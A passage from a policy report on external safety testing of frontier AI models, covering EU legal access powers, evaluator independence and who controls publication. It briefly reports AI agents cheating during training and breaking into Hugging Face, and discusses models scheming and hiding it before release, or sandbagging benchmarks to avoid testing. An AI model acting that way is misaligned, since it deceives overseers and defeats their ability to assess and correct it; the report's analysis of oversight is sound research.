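AISI has no regulation to enforce, as the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code point out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It therefore could not require Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic released it without doing so. Brundage told Fortune, as quoted by The Decoder, that nobody forces companies to work with outside experts. He thinks business customers and insurers might start to demand audits.

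Voluntary access can also come late. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that in May 2026 the European Commission was pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model, while OpenAI had already offered a model. A spokesperson said the Commission would, if necessary, get access after its legal powers began in August. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency got Mythos 5 in September, after five months of talks and an intervention by members of parliament. The arrangement was still voluntary, and Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, the same month.

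A developer that agrees to a test can also limit what it covers. Before METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they agreed a scope with OpenAI. MINT Research reports that this scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI then reported that complex cheating had increased during a training run and that training had reinforced it. This was a frank admission, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what happened in training.

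Apollo Research wants evaluators to look at exactly that. In a July 2026 proposal that MINT Research summarises, Apollo argues that a model might start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before release. A test of the finished model could then miss it. Apollo suggests three levels of access:

1. Evaluators test unfinished versions of the model.
2. They also examine the training data and the model's behaviour during training.
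3. They review how the developer responded to each warning sign.

The third level has no equivalent in MediFor, where NIST tested finished software and did not need to know how a team had built it. Developers would also have to reveal some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with tests that the developer runs on the evaluator's behalf.

### Access by law in the EU

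The EU has two ways to get outside evaluators access to a model. One is its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies that sign must have independent outside evaluators assess their most advanced models and must give those evaluators adequate access. This can include access to a model's internal activity, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

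The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) exempts a company from using outside evaluators if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. The second exemption applies only if the company foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm, the model scores at most negligibly higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, and there is no other known reason to think it riskier.

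The benchmark condition is risky because a low score counts in the developer's favour. If the developer elicits the model's abilities badly, or the model sandbags, the score could exempt the model from the outside test most likely to reveal that the score is too low. Under the code, developers should leave a safety margin for measurement error, but a few points won't make up for an ability that the benchmarks missed altogether.

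The other way is for the European Commission to demand access itself. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate serious risks, or to check compliance when the company's documents aren't enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and fine a company that refuses access. This comes closer to DARPA's power over its performers than anything in the US or UK agreements, although DARPA tested all of them on a regular schedule and the Commission has to justify each request.

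Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can request a model's weights, its source code, and any access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the test. That would help keep secret questions secret when they are sent through a developer's interface, provided the evaluator can confirm that logging is off.

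Legal powers are of little use without people who know how to test a model. The experts who drafted the safety code urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to copy AISI, which had used high pay and fast hiring to recruit people from the leading companies. The AI Office still needs more experts, but it can compel a test, which AISI cannot do despite having much of the expertise.

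### How independent is independent?

The EU's code defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It is unclear how this applies to the evaluators described above. A company that gets 2% of its income from a developer is hardly dependent on it, but one that gets 60% probably is. Free credits might count as operational dependence if the evaluator couldn't run its tests without them. In June 2026 the AI Office was still seeking views on what to require, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

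The July regulation is more specific about experts that the Commission appoints itself. The Commission must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, compared a draft of these rules with those of other EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency bars people from its scientific committees if they have worked for a drug company in the past three years. Uuk also complained that the draft overlooked research funding and free computing, and did not require experts to declare their interests. The final version requires this declaration.

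Uuk wanted to delay the strict rules because few people can do this work and many of them work for developers. He proposed letting experts come straight from industry until August 2028. He also wanted them to wait 12 months after an evaluation before taking a job with a developer, so that nobody would write a lenient report in the hope of being hired. The final regulation's section on experts requires independence during the appointment but sets no waiting period afterwards. SemaFor had no waiting period either, so Aptima was free to help market the tools it had tested.

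AVERI's founding paper, which has 48 authors, proposes a broader standard with four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor can see and verify. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the external tests developers currently use resemble the lowest level. Labelling each report with its level would be useful even without a law, because readers could tell a week of questions sent over the internet from a review of a company's internal records.

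### Who decides what to publish

NIST controlled what it published about MediFor. NIST's limits on comparisons and endorsement claims applied only to the teams. In AI model evaluations, the developer often reviews the evaluator's text, as Anthropic did with METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card.

METR has been fairly open about what such reviews remove. After readers asked about its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR researcher, listed the redactions: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He said none had changed METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight. METR also says in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it has not claimed to audit anyone.

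Evaluators have strong reasons to keep some information confidential. A developer would be foolish to give an unreleased model to an evaluator that couldn't keep a secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers testing a model see its output. Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in a piece that AISI summarises, argues for being as open as possible about an evaluation's aims and methods while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

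But confidentiality can keep useful warnings from the public. METR asks its staff not to say, outside official statements, that no company has a model close to doing a particular task, because the remark could reveal what they have seen in private. This limits what the people who know most about unreleased models can say about them. In the double-blind test of Gemini, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the public learned that the method worked but not how safe the model was.

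A developer's right to block a report would do more damage than a right to remove secrets from it. Suppose 30% of evaluations find something alarming, and developers let evaluators publish 90% of the reassuring reports but only half of the alarming ones. Only about 19% of the published reports would then be alarming, even if all of them were honest. Evaluators can avoid this by agreeing with the developer before the test that it may check for errors and ask to remove secrets, but can't change the conclusions or stop publication. They can also list what they removed, as Sato did.

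The Commission's own evaluations may be less open than METR's. Uuk pointed out that the draft regulation did not require the Commission to publish any findings, and asked for summaries with trade secrets removed. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* lists what the final version covers. The list includes protecting confidential information but not publishing findings, though the Commission could still choose to publish them.

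### Which rules need legal force?

| Rule in the forensics programmes | Use for dangerous-capability evaluations | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government pays the testers | Usable now | It needs a budget but no consent from developers |
| Government pays the builders | Unsuitable | Developers have their own money |
| Testers can't also be builders | Usable now by agreement | An evaluator can adopt the rule itself |
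| Builders can't choose their tester | Needs legal force | A developer can turn away a strict evaluator |
| Builders must hand over a working system | Needs legal force | Developers can refuse, delay or limit access |
| Builders must take every scheduled test | Needs legal force | A developer can skip the test it fears most |
| Builders can't claim an endorsement | Usable now by agreement | It costs an honest developer very little |
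| Builders can't compare results with rivals' early | Usable now by agreement | It limits advertising, but should not bind evaluators |
| Builders must discuss their methods with rivals | Unsuitable | It could expose trade secrets and weak safeguards |
| Teams that break the rules can't enter again | Unsuitable | Some developers would be glad to avoid testing |

Developers sometimes voluntarily accept the terms marked "needs legal force", and many have handed over models before release. But a voluntary agreement is least reliable when a developer expects a bad result, which is when the public most needs the test.

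A ban like the one NIST imposed on teams that broke its rules would not deter a developer that expects to do badly on a weapons test. The threat would work only if missing the test hurt the developer, for instance if insurers wouldn't cover an untested model or a regulator could keep it off the market. The European Commission can now order a model kept off the market as an urgent measure if there is a risk of serious harm and initial evidence that the company has broken the AI Act.

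A law can also require testing but leave the developer in charge of it. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year from 2028 and publish summaries. MINT Research describes these as compliance audits, so they may show whether a company followed the rules without showing what its model can do. Because the developer commissions the audit, auditors could have the same reason to be lenient that Brundage's rule tries to remove. Illinois could fix this by having a public body assign the auditor and bill the developer.
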